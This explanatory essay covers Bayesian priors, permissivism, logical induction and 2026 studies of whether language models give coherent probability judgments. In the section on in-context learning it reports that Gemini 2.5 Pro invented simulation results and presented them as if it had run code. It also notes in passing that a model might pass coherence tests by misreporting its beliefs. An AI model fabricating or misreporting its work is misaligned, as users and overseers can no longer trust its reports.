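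Schoenfield replies that people evaluate evidence by standards, and that having standards involves thinking they tend to lead to the truth. If the pill changes your belief but not your standards, you may end up with a belief that conflicts with your standards. If it changes your standards too, you should still refuse it, because you expect the new standards to be less reliable than your current ones.

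A Bayesian can think of these standards as her prior and conditional credences, and can then use a strictly proper score, such as the Brier penalty, to put numbers on the reply. After ten 1s, the frequency learner expects a Brier penalty of 0.15 from its own credences about the next print and 1.80 from the switch-expecting agent's. If a coin toss decided which of the two sets of credences it would have, its expected penalty would be about 0.98, so it refuses the toss. The switch-expecting agent also refuses, because it calculates that the toss would raise its expected penalty from 0.02 to about 0.84.

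So a permissivist with a prior has a reason not to toss the coin. But every coherent agent has the same kind of reason, even one whose prior a moderate permissivist would reject, and having such a reason therefore doesn't show that a prior is any good.

White also argues that the same evidence can't support both a claim and its negation. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* (Tokhadze 2022) traces this argument to the principle that evidential support is objective, meaning that if some evidence makes it rational for one agent to believe a hypothesis, it makes it rational for all agents. Schoenfield answers that, for permissivists, what the evidence supports depends on which permissible set of standards is used to assess it. The same evidence can then support a claim under one set and its negation under another, but never both under the same set.

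Schoenfield admits that an agent has no reason for trusting its standards that is independent of those standards. But a defender of uniqueness can't give an independent reason for thinking that her own standards are the only rational ones either. That seems right, and it means that accepting uniqueness doesn't give an agent's standards any independent support. Unlike defenders of uniqueness, permissivists also have to explain how other standards can be just as rational as their own but less likely to lead to the truth. Schoenfield's explanation is that rationality consists of general principles about what counts in favour of what, and these don't determine exactly how much weight each consideration gets.

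In *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, Simpson (2017) argues that Schoenfield's appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem. He instead connects the standards a person should use to her cognitive abilities. This could give some programs a reason for their priors. For example, a program with hardly any memory might do well to count 1s and ignore their order. But his approach wouldn't help explain why two copies of one program should start from different priors.

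### A prior chosen by accident

An agent might also discover that its prior was the result of a coin toss. Schoenfield discusses a human version, in which a woman believes in God after much thought about the arguments, then learns that the same evidence would have made her an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere. Should this make her less confident?

Schoenfield compares two principles about when you must lose confidence in a belief. The first applies if, leaving aside your reasoning on the question, you would have expected a significant chance of ending up with an *irrational* belief, and the second applies if you would have expected a significant chance of a *false* one. She rejects the second because it would require people to give up their beliefs in every permissive case, even if nothing odd had influenced them. Under the first, the believer can keep her confidence as long as both upbringings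 would have given her rational standards.

Suppose the frequency learner's designer tossed a coin to choose between its prior and a slower learner's. If both priors are rational, the agent need not change its confidence. If the alternative was the switch-expecting agent's prior and that prior is irrational, the agent had a 1/2 chance of ending up irrational, and under Schoenfield's principle it should be less confident. Conditionalization may not require this. The designer's coin has no effect on the device, so an agent whose prior treats the two as independent won't change its predictions when it conditionalizes on the toss. To respond to such news, an agent needs a prior that already treats the history of its construction as evidence.

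### What is good about being rational?

In *Immoderately rational*, Horowitz (2013) challenges moderate permissivism by imagining a spa treatment that would make your little brother believe whatever his evidence supports. The treatment sounds like a good present, and a theory of rationality should be able to explain why.

An M-Phi post, *How permissive is rationality?* (2021), sets out her argument. Someone who permits every coherent credence function can say that credences are rational exactly when an agent who holds them expects them to be the most accurate. A defender of uniqueness can say that the rational credences are the ones that an agent with the single rational credence function expects to be the most accurate. But suppose a moderate permits only credences from 0.6 to 0.8 in a claim. An agent at 0.8 expects a Brier penalty of 0.1601 from a credence of 0.81 and 0.17 from a credence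 of 0.7, counting only the claim itself. This rational agent expects an irrational credence to be more accurate than a rational one, so the moderate has to explain why that agent should want anyone to be rational.

The post's first reply is that 0.8 does better in expectation than 0.81 according to every permitted credence. Every credence function outside the permitted set has such an alternative if the set is closed and contains all weighted averages of its members. But this defends rational credences by appeal to their own expectations, which someone who doubts their value has no reason to care about. The uniqueness answer has the same gap. It also isn't obviously good for a credence function to do best by its own expectations, since in a bad one this looks more like a flaw.

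The post therefore defines rationality as freedom from certain flaws. Being dominated is one flaw, and a moderate can add others, such as risking too high a penalty. A coherent agent whose credence in a claim is between 0.4 and 0.6 can't incur a total Brier penalty above 0.72 for the claim and its negation.

That limit works poorly for the device. After ten 1s, the frequency learner risks a penalty of 1.68 on the next print, so applying the limit at every stage would forbid it to learn. If we apply the limit only to the first print, it permits an agent that gives credence 0.45 to "ten 1s, then only 0s", 0.45 to "ten 0s, then only 1s" and the remaining 0.1 to the frequency learner's view. This agent starts with credence 1/2 in a 1, but after ten 1s its credence in another 1 is about 0.02. To exclude such an agent, a moderate needs a norm about which patterns to expect.

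### Can evidence favour a pattern by itself?

In *Not Enough There There*, Titelbaum (2010) argues that no such norm can come from the evidence alone. His argument generalizes Goodman's puzzle about grue. A print is a "blip" if it is a 1 among the first ten prints or a 0 after that. Each of the device's ten prints so far is both a 1 and a blip. One hypothesis is that the eleventh print will be a 1, and another is that it will be a blip, which would make it a 0. If we swap the words "1" and "blip" throughout, the two hypotheses change places while the description of the evidence stays the same. A rule that depends only on the form of the sentences therefore can't favour one hypothesis over the other.

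Titelbaum proves that, for any evidence and any two hypotheses that have no special logical connections, someone can construct a language in which swapping words exchanges the hypotheses and leaves the evidence unchanged. So evidence can favour one hypothesis over another, without entailing anything about either, only if certain properties are already marked as special.

The obvious reply is that being a 1 is a real property of a print, while being a blip is a contrived one. Titelbaum allows that some properties may be special in this way, but asks how an agent could discover which ones are. Nothing the agent observes entails that a property is special, so it would have to work this out from what its evidence supports, and it can't tell what its evidence supports until it knows which properties are special.

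Titelbaum considers several ways out of the circle. For example, an agent might know without evidence which properties are special, or evidence might objectively favour some hypotheses although agents can never tell when it does. He concludes that, apart from cases of entailment, what evidence favours usually depends on something about the agent. In a Bayesian agent, the prior plays this role.

His result makes uniqueness harder to defend, but it doesn't prove that priors are optional. A defender of uniqueness can still claim to know without evidence that "1" is a better word than "blip". Without that kind of knowledge, the defender has to say that there is a uniquely rational prior but nobody can identify it.

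### Principles that don't come from performance

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that if evidence and coherence both leave the prior open, performance can't settle it either, because every precise account of good performance either permits a very wide range of beliefs or relies on assumptions of its own. Long-run guarantees are of little use to an agent that may get only one chance. A good track record helps only if the agent has reason to think that whatever caused its past success still applies. For example, trusting your gut may be a good way to judge people but not to pick stocks.

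They therefore turn to what they call non-pragmatic principles, such as Occam's razor and the principle of indifference. People accept these principles because they find them compelling on reflection, not because the principles have been shown to perform well.

Clifton and DiGiovanni compare choosing a prior with ethics. We don't have to believe in mind-independent moral facts to think that "I happen to care only about my neighbours, and that's that" is a poor place to stop thinking. Similarly, someone who can't prove that her prior is correct can still ask which principles she finds most compelling and revise her opinions to fit. On this view, she can have reasons for her prior even if coherence doesn't require it.

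The comparison is more useful to designers than to an ideal Bayesian agent. A person may notice that she treats the eleventh print differently from the tenth for no reason she can accept, and change her mind. An agent that changes its credences only by conditionalizing can't do this, so without new evidence the switch-expecting agent would still expect the switch, however long it reflected.

Where their principles don't settle what to believe, Clifton and DiGiovanni favour suspending judgement, which they represent with imprecise credences. They accept that this may leave people who want to do good without guidance about the distant future. The approach also requires the other principles to rule out many coherent priors first. If an agent suspended judgement among *all* coherent priors, its credence that the next print is a 1 would range from 0 to 1 before the first print, and still would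 after a million 1s.

One reader of the post objected that they didn't know anybody who thought avoiding dominated strategies was a complete guide to action. Another thought "winning" was loose enough to include fitting the evidence. The authors answered that this looseness was part of their complaint, since people appeal to "winning" without saying what they mean by it.

A more substantial objection was that suspending judgement about an activity doesn't make every *plan* acceptable. Suppose you have no idea whether funding some research does more good than harm. A report that is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable is about to appear. You could give $1,000 whatever it concludes, or give $2,000 if it is favourable and nothing if it isn't. Let a dollar do $g$ units of good if the report is favourable and $b$ if it isn't. The second plan's advantage is

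$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2000g - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1000g + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1000b\right) = 500(g - b)$$

This is positive whenever $g$ is greater than $b$, even if both are negative. So the second plan beats the first under every probability function that treats the report as informative. DiGiovanni replied that real research has messy side effects, so an agent may still be unable to compare finding out more with doing something else entirely. Both points seem correct, so suspending judgement rules out some plans but may not settle whether to give anything.

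### Judging a prior from outside

Perhaps an agent doesn't need to justify its own prior, and someone else could judge it by how reliable it is in the actual world. If the device goes on printing 1s, the frequency learner will predict it better than the fixed-odds agent, whatever anyone thinks of their rationality. *Permissivism and the Truth-Connection* notes that Matthew Kopec and Michael Titelbaum have connected permissivism with the reliability of people's methods. Even this test might permit more than one prior, because two methods that are each right nine times out of ten can disagree about a particular case.

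Estimates of reliability depend on the assessor's prior, although the facts about reliability don't depend on anyone's. An assessor who goes by the first ten prints will choose the switch-expecting agent, which gave those prints ten times the credence that the frequency learner did. To prefer the frequency learner, the assessor must already doubt that the device will switch.

A designer often has evidence that the agent lacks. Suppose she has seen three similar devices each print ten 1s and then an eleventh. If the new device also prints ten 1s, Laplace's rule gives her a credence of 4/5 that its eleventh print will be a 1. The table gives the Brier penalties she expects for that eleventh print.

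| Agent | Credence in another 1 after ten | Penalty the designer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency learner | 0.917 | 0.35 |
| Fixed-odds agent | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Switch-expecting agent | 0.009 | 1.57 |
| An agent that shares the designer's credence | 0.8 | 0.32 |

Because the measure is strictly proper, the designer always expects the best results from an agent that shares her own credences. She can give the new agent a prior that reflects her evidence, so the agent's starting point has a reason behind it even though the agent itself has seen nothing. (She should also tell the agent where its prior came from. If it later reads her records of the three devices and treats them as news, it will count the same evidence twice and raise its credence from 0.8 to 7/8.)

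This answers the practical question of why the agent has this prior, but it doesn't make the prior compulsory. A designer who expected a switch could look at the same three devices, attribute them to coincidence and build the agent that expects a switch. Each designer would think the other's agent was worse, and each would be relying on a prior that no earlier designer had chosen for her.

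## Do the theorems bind an agent that cannot work out every logical consequence?

The probability axioms require an agent to have credence 1 in whatever is true in every possibility, which on the usual reading includes every truth of logic and mathematics. Philosophers call an agent that meets this demand logically omniscient. Participants in the dispute over priors assume that an agent can be coherent, and therefore that it can meet this demand.

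*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give credence 1/10 to each of the ten possible values. But suppose the digit is 7. A mathematical truth follows from any statement, so the fact that the digit is 7 follows from 1 + 1 = 2, and a coherent agent must be as sure of the first as it is of the second. The statistician I. J. Good had noticed this problem by 1950.

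A bookmaker who has done the calculation can guarantee a profit by buying a dollar ticket on 7 from the agent for 10 cents and selling the agent dollar tickets on the other nine digits for 10 cents each. The agent pays a net 80 cents, wins nothing and owes a dollar, so it loses $1.80. The accuracy argument also counts against the agent, because its Brier penalty is 0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90, while certainty in 7 has a penalty of 0 in every possible state of the world.

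This agent can discover its mistake only by calculating the digit, whereas the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain needed only to add two numbers. If it tries to become coherent by picking a digit at random and becoming certain of it, its expected penalty doubles to 1.80. It also doesn't have the divided mind that Armendt saw behind sure losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can doubt Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she hasn't heard about the proof, without giving two different values to the same option.

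### No program can be coherent about everything

A computer can find that digit quickly, but no amount of computing makes a program coherent about everything. Putnam's argument against Carnap applies here too. For any program that assigns a credence to every claim about what programs print, we can write a second program that runs the first to get its credences on whether the second will print 0 or 1, then prints the digit with the lower credence (or 1 if there is a tie). We can prove which digit the second program prints by following its steps, so the axioms require a credence of 0 or 1 in the claim that it prints that digit, and the first program's credence is wrong by at least 1/2.

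One could weaken the axioms to require credence 1 only for the truths of propositional logic, as some versions described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy do. These truths depend only on how words like "and", "or" and "not" connect simpler statements, so a program can check them, although the obvious method needs $2^{300}$ cases for a claim built from 300 simple statements. But propositional logic doesn't rule out a digit being both a 3 and a 7, so an agent could satisfy these axioms and still face a sure loss by giving credence 0.9 to each of the ten possible values.

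### Hacking's norm

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed judging an agent by what is *personally possible* for it, meaning anything it doesn't know to be false. An agent can know several things without knowing everything that follows from them. On this approach, a loss is certain only if it happens in every personal possibility.

Before the agent does the calculation, all ten values are personally possible. The bookmaker's trades cost the agent $1.80 if the digit is a 7 but earn it 20 cents if it is anything else, so they no longer count as a Dutch Book. If the agent knows that exactly one value is right, credences of 0.2 in each value still expose it to a Dutch Book, because it would pay $2 for the ten tickets and get back $1.

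Richard Pettigrew developed an accuracy version of this norm. The geometric proof of the dominance theorem still works if some corners represent states of affairs that are impossible for reasons the agent hasn't discovered. Whichever digit is correct, the total penalty is 1.00 for credences of 0.2 and 0.90 for credences of 0.1. If the agent then works out that the digit is odd, it can conditionalize on that as it would on an observation, which gives it a credence of 1/5 in each odd value.

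Hacking's norm gives the agent more freedom than the original axioms, which permitted only one set of credences about the digit. It permits any ten non-negative credences that sum to 1, including 0.91 for a 7 and 0.01 for each other digit. The agent now needs a prior about mathematics as well as one about the world, and the theorems do not determine either.

The norm may also be too lenient, because an agent that never reasons would rarely violate it. For example, an agent that knows P and knows that P implies Q, but has not inferred Q from them, can have a low credence in Q without violating the norm.

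One remedy is to treat thinking as an action with costs and benefits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that Leonard Savage was asking for this in 1967. Suppose an agent with a credence of 1/10 that the digit is a 7 is offered, for 8 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. If the agent buys without calculating, its expected gain is 2 cents. If it calculates first and buys only when the digit is a 7, its expected gain is 0.1 × 92 = 9.2 cents, so the calculation is worth up to 7.2 cents. But that figure depends on the agent's credence. With a credence of 1/100, it would expect to gain less than a cent by calculating.

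### Degrees of incoherence

Another response is to keep the original axioms as an ideal that real agents can approach but not reach. The philosopher Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, has explained why getting closer is worthwhile even for an agent that never reaches the ideal. The explanation relies on measuring how incoherent credences are, for example by the size of the sure loss they permit for a given stake. Staffel and De Bona found that an agent can reduce its incoherence in ways that guarantee both smaller sure losses and greater accuracy.

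If the rain agent, for example, lowers both credences from 0.6 to 0.55, its sure loss falls from 20 cents to 10, and its Brier penalty falls from 0.52 to 0.505 whatever the weather. The direction of the change matters, because moving to credences of 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain would also reduce the sure loss to 10 cents but would raise the penalty to 1.45 if it stays dry.

For the digit of π, the agent doesn't know which way to move its credences. The only coherent credences are 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. Suppose the agent raises its credence in one digit from 0.1 to 0.19 and lowers the rest to 0.09. Its penalty falls to 0.729 if that digit is correct and rises to 0.929 otherwise. By its original credences, the expected penalty is 0.909, which is worse than the 0.90 penalty for leaving them unchanged. So the ideal helps an agent correct inconsistencies it can find, but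 doesn't help it choose credences about a calculation it hasn't done.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that coherence may be one of several ideals that can conflict. An incoherent agent might then still be rational if it managed its opinions as well as its goals and limits allowed. It might even be more rational than an agent that stayed consistent by forming no opinion about the digit.

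### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues asked how an agent's credences should change as it keeps thinking. In their setup, the agent posts a price each day for a ticket on every mathematical sentence. A ticket is worth a dollar if its sentence is true. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. On day $n$, it might list everything that Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, can prove in at most $n$ characters.

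The agent's opponents are traders. Each trader is a program that must write down its strategy for day $n$ in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. This excludes a trader that works out every consequence of the axioms before betting.

Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day 100. A trader who buys one ticket a day risks at most about $50 before then, and afterwards makes a certain profit of 50 cents a day forever. The trader *exploits* the agent, meaning that its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Both are calculated by valuing its tickets in every world that propositional logic and the theorems published so far have not ruled out.

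An agent is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it. This criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch Books, because it covers only strategies that a program can find reasonably quickly and allows sure losses whose total stays below some limit.

The main theorem is that a program can meet this standard. The program combines all the efficient traders into one, giving each a fixed budget and giving later traders on the list less and less weight. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars in any world. Over all the days together, these gains come to no more than

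$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{8} + \dots = 1$$

dollar. Such prices always exist because the traders must respond smoothly to prices. Without that condition, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would cause trouble. At any price below 50 cents it is true and traders would buy it, and at any higher price it is false and they would sell. A smooth strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

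### What follows in the limit

Several results follow from the criterion alone, and the proofs mostly describe a trader who would get rich if the result were false.

- The price of each sentence eventually settles down. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- The final prices are coherent, with a price of one dollar for every theorem.
- No sentence that the axioms leave undecided ends up at 0 or 1. If its price sank towards 0, a trader could buy one ticket for 50 cents, another for 25, another for 12.5 and so on. The trader would risk a dollar in all, with no limit on the possible winnings.
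- If a program can quickly generate an endless list of theorems, the price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ approaches a dollar, even if its proof won't appear for millions of years.
- If no efficient method predicts certain ever-later digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" on the day that digit's turn comes approaches 10 cents.

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a brief summary of the work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also mention that logical inductors strongly trust their own reasoning.

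The last result on the list comes closer than anything else in these theories to explaining why 1/10 is a sensible credence. But it applies to an infinite sequence of digits and guarantees nothing about the 87,653rd digit in particular. The agent may have calculated that digit long before the prices get close to 10 cents.

The criterion counts some gains that a trader may never collect. Suppose the axioms prove "P or Q" but can never settle which of the two is true, and a ticket on either sentence pays $1 if that sentence is true. A trader buys ten tickets on P at 20 cents and ten on Q at 30 cents, spending $5. Once "P or Q" is proved, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, even though they may never pay out. Researchers have since explored bets that do get settled, for example through a game in which one player names a supposed counterexample to a general claim and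 the other checks it.

### Early credences

The criterion allows almost any prices at the start. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could set every price to zero on day 23, and one could also do so for the first billion days. For those billion days, two logical inductors can therefore disagree as much as any two agents could, and neither has to be coherent.

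There is also no general way to calculate when the bad period will end. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any threshold below a dollar, and calculate a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that threshold if the sentence were a theorem. You could then search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a day on which its price was too low for a theorem. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below a dollar. You could therefore decide whether any sentence is a theorem, which no program can do.

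The limiting prices are more restricted. If we add a symbol for each print of the digit-printing device, and the axioms don't constrain these symbols, the limiting prices amount to a prior over the device's behaviour. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this prior's credence in any finite sequence can't fall below some fixed fraction of the Solomonoff prior's. The frequency learner violates this bound. It prices a ticket on a run of one 1 at 1/2, a run of three at 1/4, a run of seven at 1/8, and so on. A trader who buys one ticket on each of these runs spends at most a dollar in total, and the trader's winnings grow without limit if the device prints 1s for ever. The fixed-odds agent and the switch-expecting agent violate the bound for the same reason.

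This betting criterion excludes some coherent priors, although not for allowing a sure loss, since the trader may well lose money if the device prints a 0. The argument resembles the one for regularity, but with infinitely many bets instead of one, and someone who rejected that argument could reject this one too.

As with regularity, the agents could also pass with tiny changes. The switch-expecting agent could set aside a billionth of its credence for a coherent version of the Solomonoff prior and still expect the switch. To see why the criterion can't object, start with any logical inductor and multiply its credence in every world that begins with ten 1s and a 0 by a thousand, then rescale so that the total is 1 again. A trader could imitate any strategy against the new prices by making larger or smaller bets against the old ones, and its gains and losses would differ by at most a constant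 factor. If the old prices kept its gains within some limit, so will the new ones. (On any particular day the old prices are only roughly coherent, so a full proof would need more care.)

The criterion therefore constrains how credences develop rather than what they are on each day, and for undecided questions it only weakly constrains the values they settle on. A designer who runs the algorithm still has to order the traders and assign their budgets, and these choices serve much of the function of a prior. If a trader with a large enough budget bets that the device will switch after ten 1s, the agent will expect the switch.

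## Do current language models have coherent credences, and where do their priors come from?

Nobody writes down a prior when building a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A company trains the network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, then trains it further to give useful answers. If a user asks how likely a recession is, the model will give a number. In 2026 several groups tested whether recent models' answers to such questions obey the probability axioms.

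### What counts as a model's credence?

A model's credence could be the probability it states or the probability it gives to "yes" as the next token after a question. A model computes a probability for every possible token before it outputs one. Some researchers train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the network's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. Others look at the model's choices.

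These methods can disagree. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) checks whether a model's credences in a statement and its negation add up to 1. For the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, the violation is 0.293 when the credences are taken from the first token of the answer and 0.122 when the model states them as numbers. Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly, has a smaller violation, 0.064, but its credences in a set of three exclusive possibilities add up to 0.14 too much.

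Estimates from probes score even worse on coherence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that no model's probe estimates meet all four coherence conditions in more than 0.206% of cases. But the conditions have to hold to within one part in a hundred million, so noisy estimates would almost never pass.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) compared models' stated probabilities with their decisions. In separate sessions, a model estimated the chance that a patient had a condition and decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects everything the model has worked out about the patient, the decision should add no information about the patient for someone who already knows that probability. The decisions did add information in all sixteen combinations of model and medical task.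 Including the decision improved predictions of the patient's true condition by about 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The stated probabilities therefore omitted some of what the models had worked out, though not much for the stronger models. A model could also pass such tests by skilfully misreporting its beliefs.

Some philosophers doubt that language models have credences we can measure. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They argue that even if models do have credences, current experiments may not be tracking them. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) define a model's credences by its next-token probabilities, and conclude that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others.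 Goldstein (2024), in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the way a next-word predictor works guarantees that its forecasts about the world will be incoherent. Since no program can be coherent about everything, it is more useful to know how incoherent a model is, and where, than whether it is incoherent at all.

This dispute makes no difference to a bookmaker, who can exploit incoherent prices whether or not they express beliefs.

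### The size of the Dutch Book

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, gave fifteen models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and divided the next day's return into four ranges. They asked for the probability of each of the 14 events that one can build from those ranges, using a separate session for each event. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against a model at its stated probabilities.

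In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The bookmaker buys tickets on the two separate ranges from the model and sells it a ticket on the combination. With a third of a dollar on each, the guaranteed profit is

$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.4000 - 0.3833}{3} \approx 0.011$$

or about 1.1 cents.

The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which lost 0.2 cents per dollar on average, while Mistral Small 3.2 lost 20 cents. OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, yet it was more coherent than newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

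GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence depended heavily on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. It almost disappeared when they asked about all 14 events in one prompt, and rose when they added a news headline or even a note that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. Some irrelevant notes, such as one reporting a gut feeling of 70%, had a far larger effect, and the worst raised incoherence about tenfold. Random variation wasn't the main cause, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions.

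Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar contrast in forecasts of political and economic events. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. Across separate chats, most scenarios produced a Dutch Book for almost every combination of model and axiom. Within a single chat, Gemini's Dutch Book rate fell to 10%, and the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios.

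Those rates should be read with caution because Filbry and colleagues counted every discrepancy, however small. They also treated a court "blocking" a rule and "striking it down" as the same event, although a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

A model that has given a 35% chance of a blockade can make its next answer coherent by subtracting 35 from 100. It can't do this in a new chat, where it doesn't have the earlier answer. Separate chats are therefore like the copies of one program that bought the rain and no-rain tickets separately. Filbry and colleagues recommend that AI systems for science keep an explicit record of their beliefs across conversations.

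### Beliefs about hidden causes

Some inconsistencies are harder to remove by subtraction. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested the law of total probability, which requires a credence to equal the average of the credences an agent would have if it knew some further fact, weighted by how likely each version of that fact is. In one of his examples, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. One of them is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, so the overall chance should be

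$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

Potash asked seven models for each of these numbers in separate sessions and compared the direct answer with the one implied by the parts. He measured the gap in log-odds, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some questions in three different wordings, to separate unstable answers from inconsistencies that persist across wordings.

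| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap gives large errors more weight and covers fewer questions, so it can exceed the average gap. The two best models were within two percentage points of coherence on average. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scattered around coherent values, while Gemini's were often inconsistent in the same way under every wording. Asking several times and averaging the answers would therefore help more with GLM than with Gemini. The estimates are rough. For Opus, the data are compatible with a persistent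 gap anywhere from 0 to 0.14.

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence, either across models or when the same model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another. All the models did well on simple problems that stated every number, but did much worse on claims with several linked parts and verbal evidence.

Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). This partly follows from arithmetic, since two different answers to one question can't both be right. The correlation is still useful because a user can calculate the gap without knowing the right answer.

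### The first checks on model forecasters

Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found such failures in older models. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, they combined models' judgments about related events in ways that would give fixed totals if the judgments were coherent. The totals often deviated from these values, and the deviations were systematic and resembled those of people.

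Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices move with each trade. If a model gives a proposition credence $p$ and its negation credence $q$, that profit is

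$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1 and give a profit of 0.01. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is equally far from 1, but they give a profit of 0.057 because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1.

The more consistent forecasters also had better Brier scores, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. Paleka and colleagues also built a program that generated related questions and adjusted a model's answers to make them more consistent with one another. The answers became more consistent on the checks the program optimized for, but not on other checks, and the forecasts were no more accurate. One would expect this if consistency and accuracy both come from a better grasp of the subject, because adjusting the answers afterwards doesn't improve that grasp.

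### Do models learn as Bayesians do?

A language model's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, but its predictions change as the conversation supplies evidence. Researchers call this in-context learning. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it with a property that the frequency learner has. After ten 1s, the frequency learner gives another 1 a credence of 11/12. Suppose it imagines the next print by drawing from its own credences. If it draws a 1, its credence in a further 1 rises to 12/13, and if it draws a 0, it falls to 11/13. The average is

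$$\tfrac{11}{12} \times \tfrac{12}{13} + \tfrac{1}{12} \times \tfrac{11}{13} = \tfrac{11}{12}$$

so imagined data don't change its forecast on average. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), Falck and colleagues found that the forecasts of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B drifted instead, especially on longer sequences.

The drift doesn't prove incoherence, because the property holds only for agents that treat the order of the data as irrelevant, or nearly so. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) calls it a necessary condition for Bayesian learning from exchangeable data. The switch-expecting agent is coherent but fails the test. After nine 1s, it is almost certain that the tenth print will be a 1, but its credence that the eleventh will be a 1 is only 0.01. A drifting model may also have a coherent prior under which the order matters, though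 that would be a poor prior for repeated coin tosses.

We can test whether an agent is Bayesian, whatever its prior, by checking whether its changes of mind are predictable. They shouldn't be, because a Bayesian agent's current credence is a weighted average of the credences it might have later. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this test to measure entrenchment, the tendency to move further towards what one already believes.

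Filbry and colleagues avoided uncertainty about the model's prior by supplying one. They invented classes of protein and gave the models each class's exact statistical properties and prior probability, along with the results of experiments on an unknown sample. In one example with four classes, the correct probabilities for the two remaining classes were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and got both exactly right with reasoning.

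In a harder version, no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this and chose a suitable simulation method, but it could not run code. It made up results and reported them as if it had run the simulation, giving one class a probability of 0.847 when the correct figure was 0.261. Once it could run code, it answered 0.266. These experiments show that some current models can follow Bayes' rule from a prior they are given, but they don't show what prior a model uses when it isn't given one.

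### Coherent about text

Every language model is coherent in one sense. It gives each possible next token a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1. Multiplying the probabilities of each successive token in a text, as in Yudkowsky's construction, gives a coherent prior over texts. Incoherence appears when we interpret the same probabilities as credences about the world.

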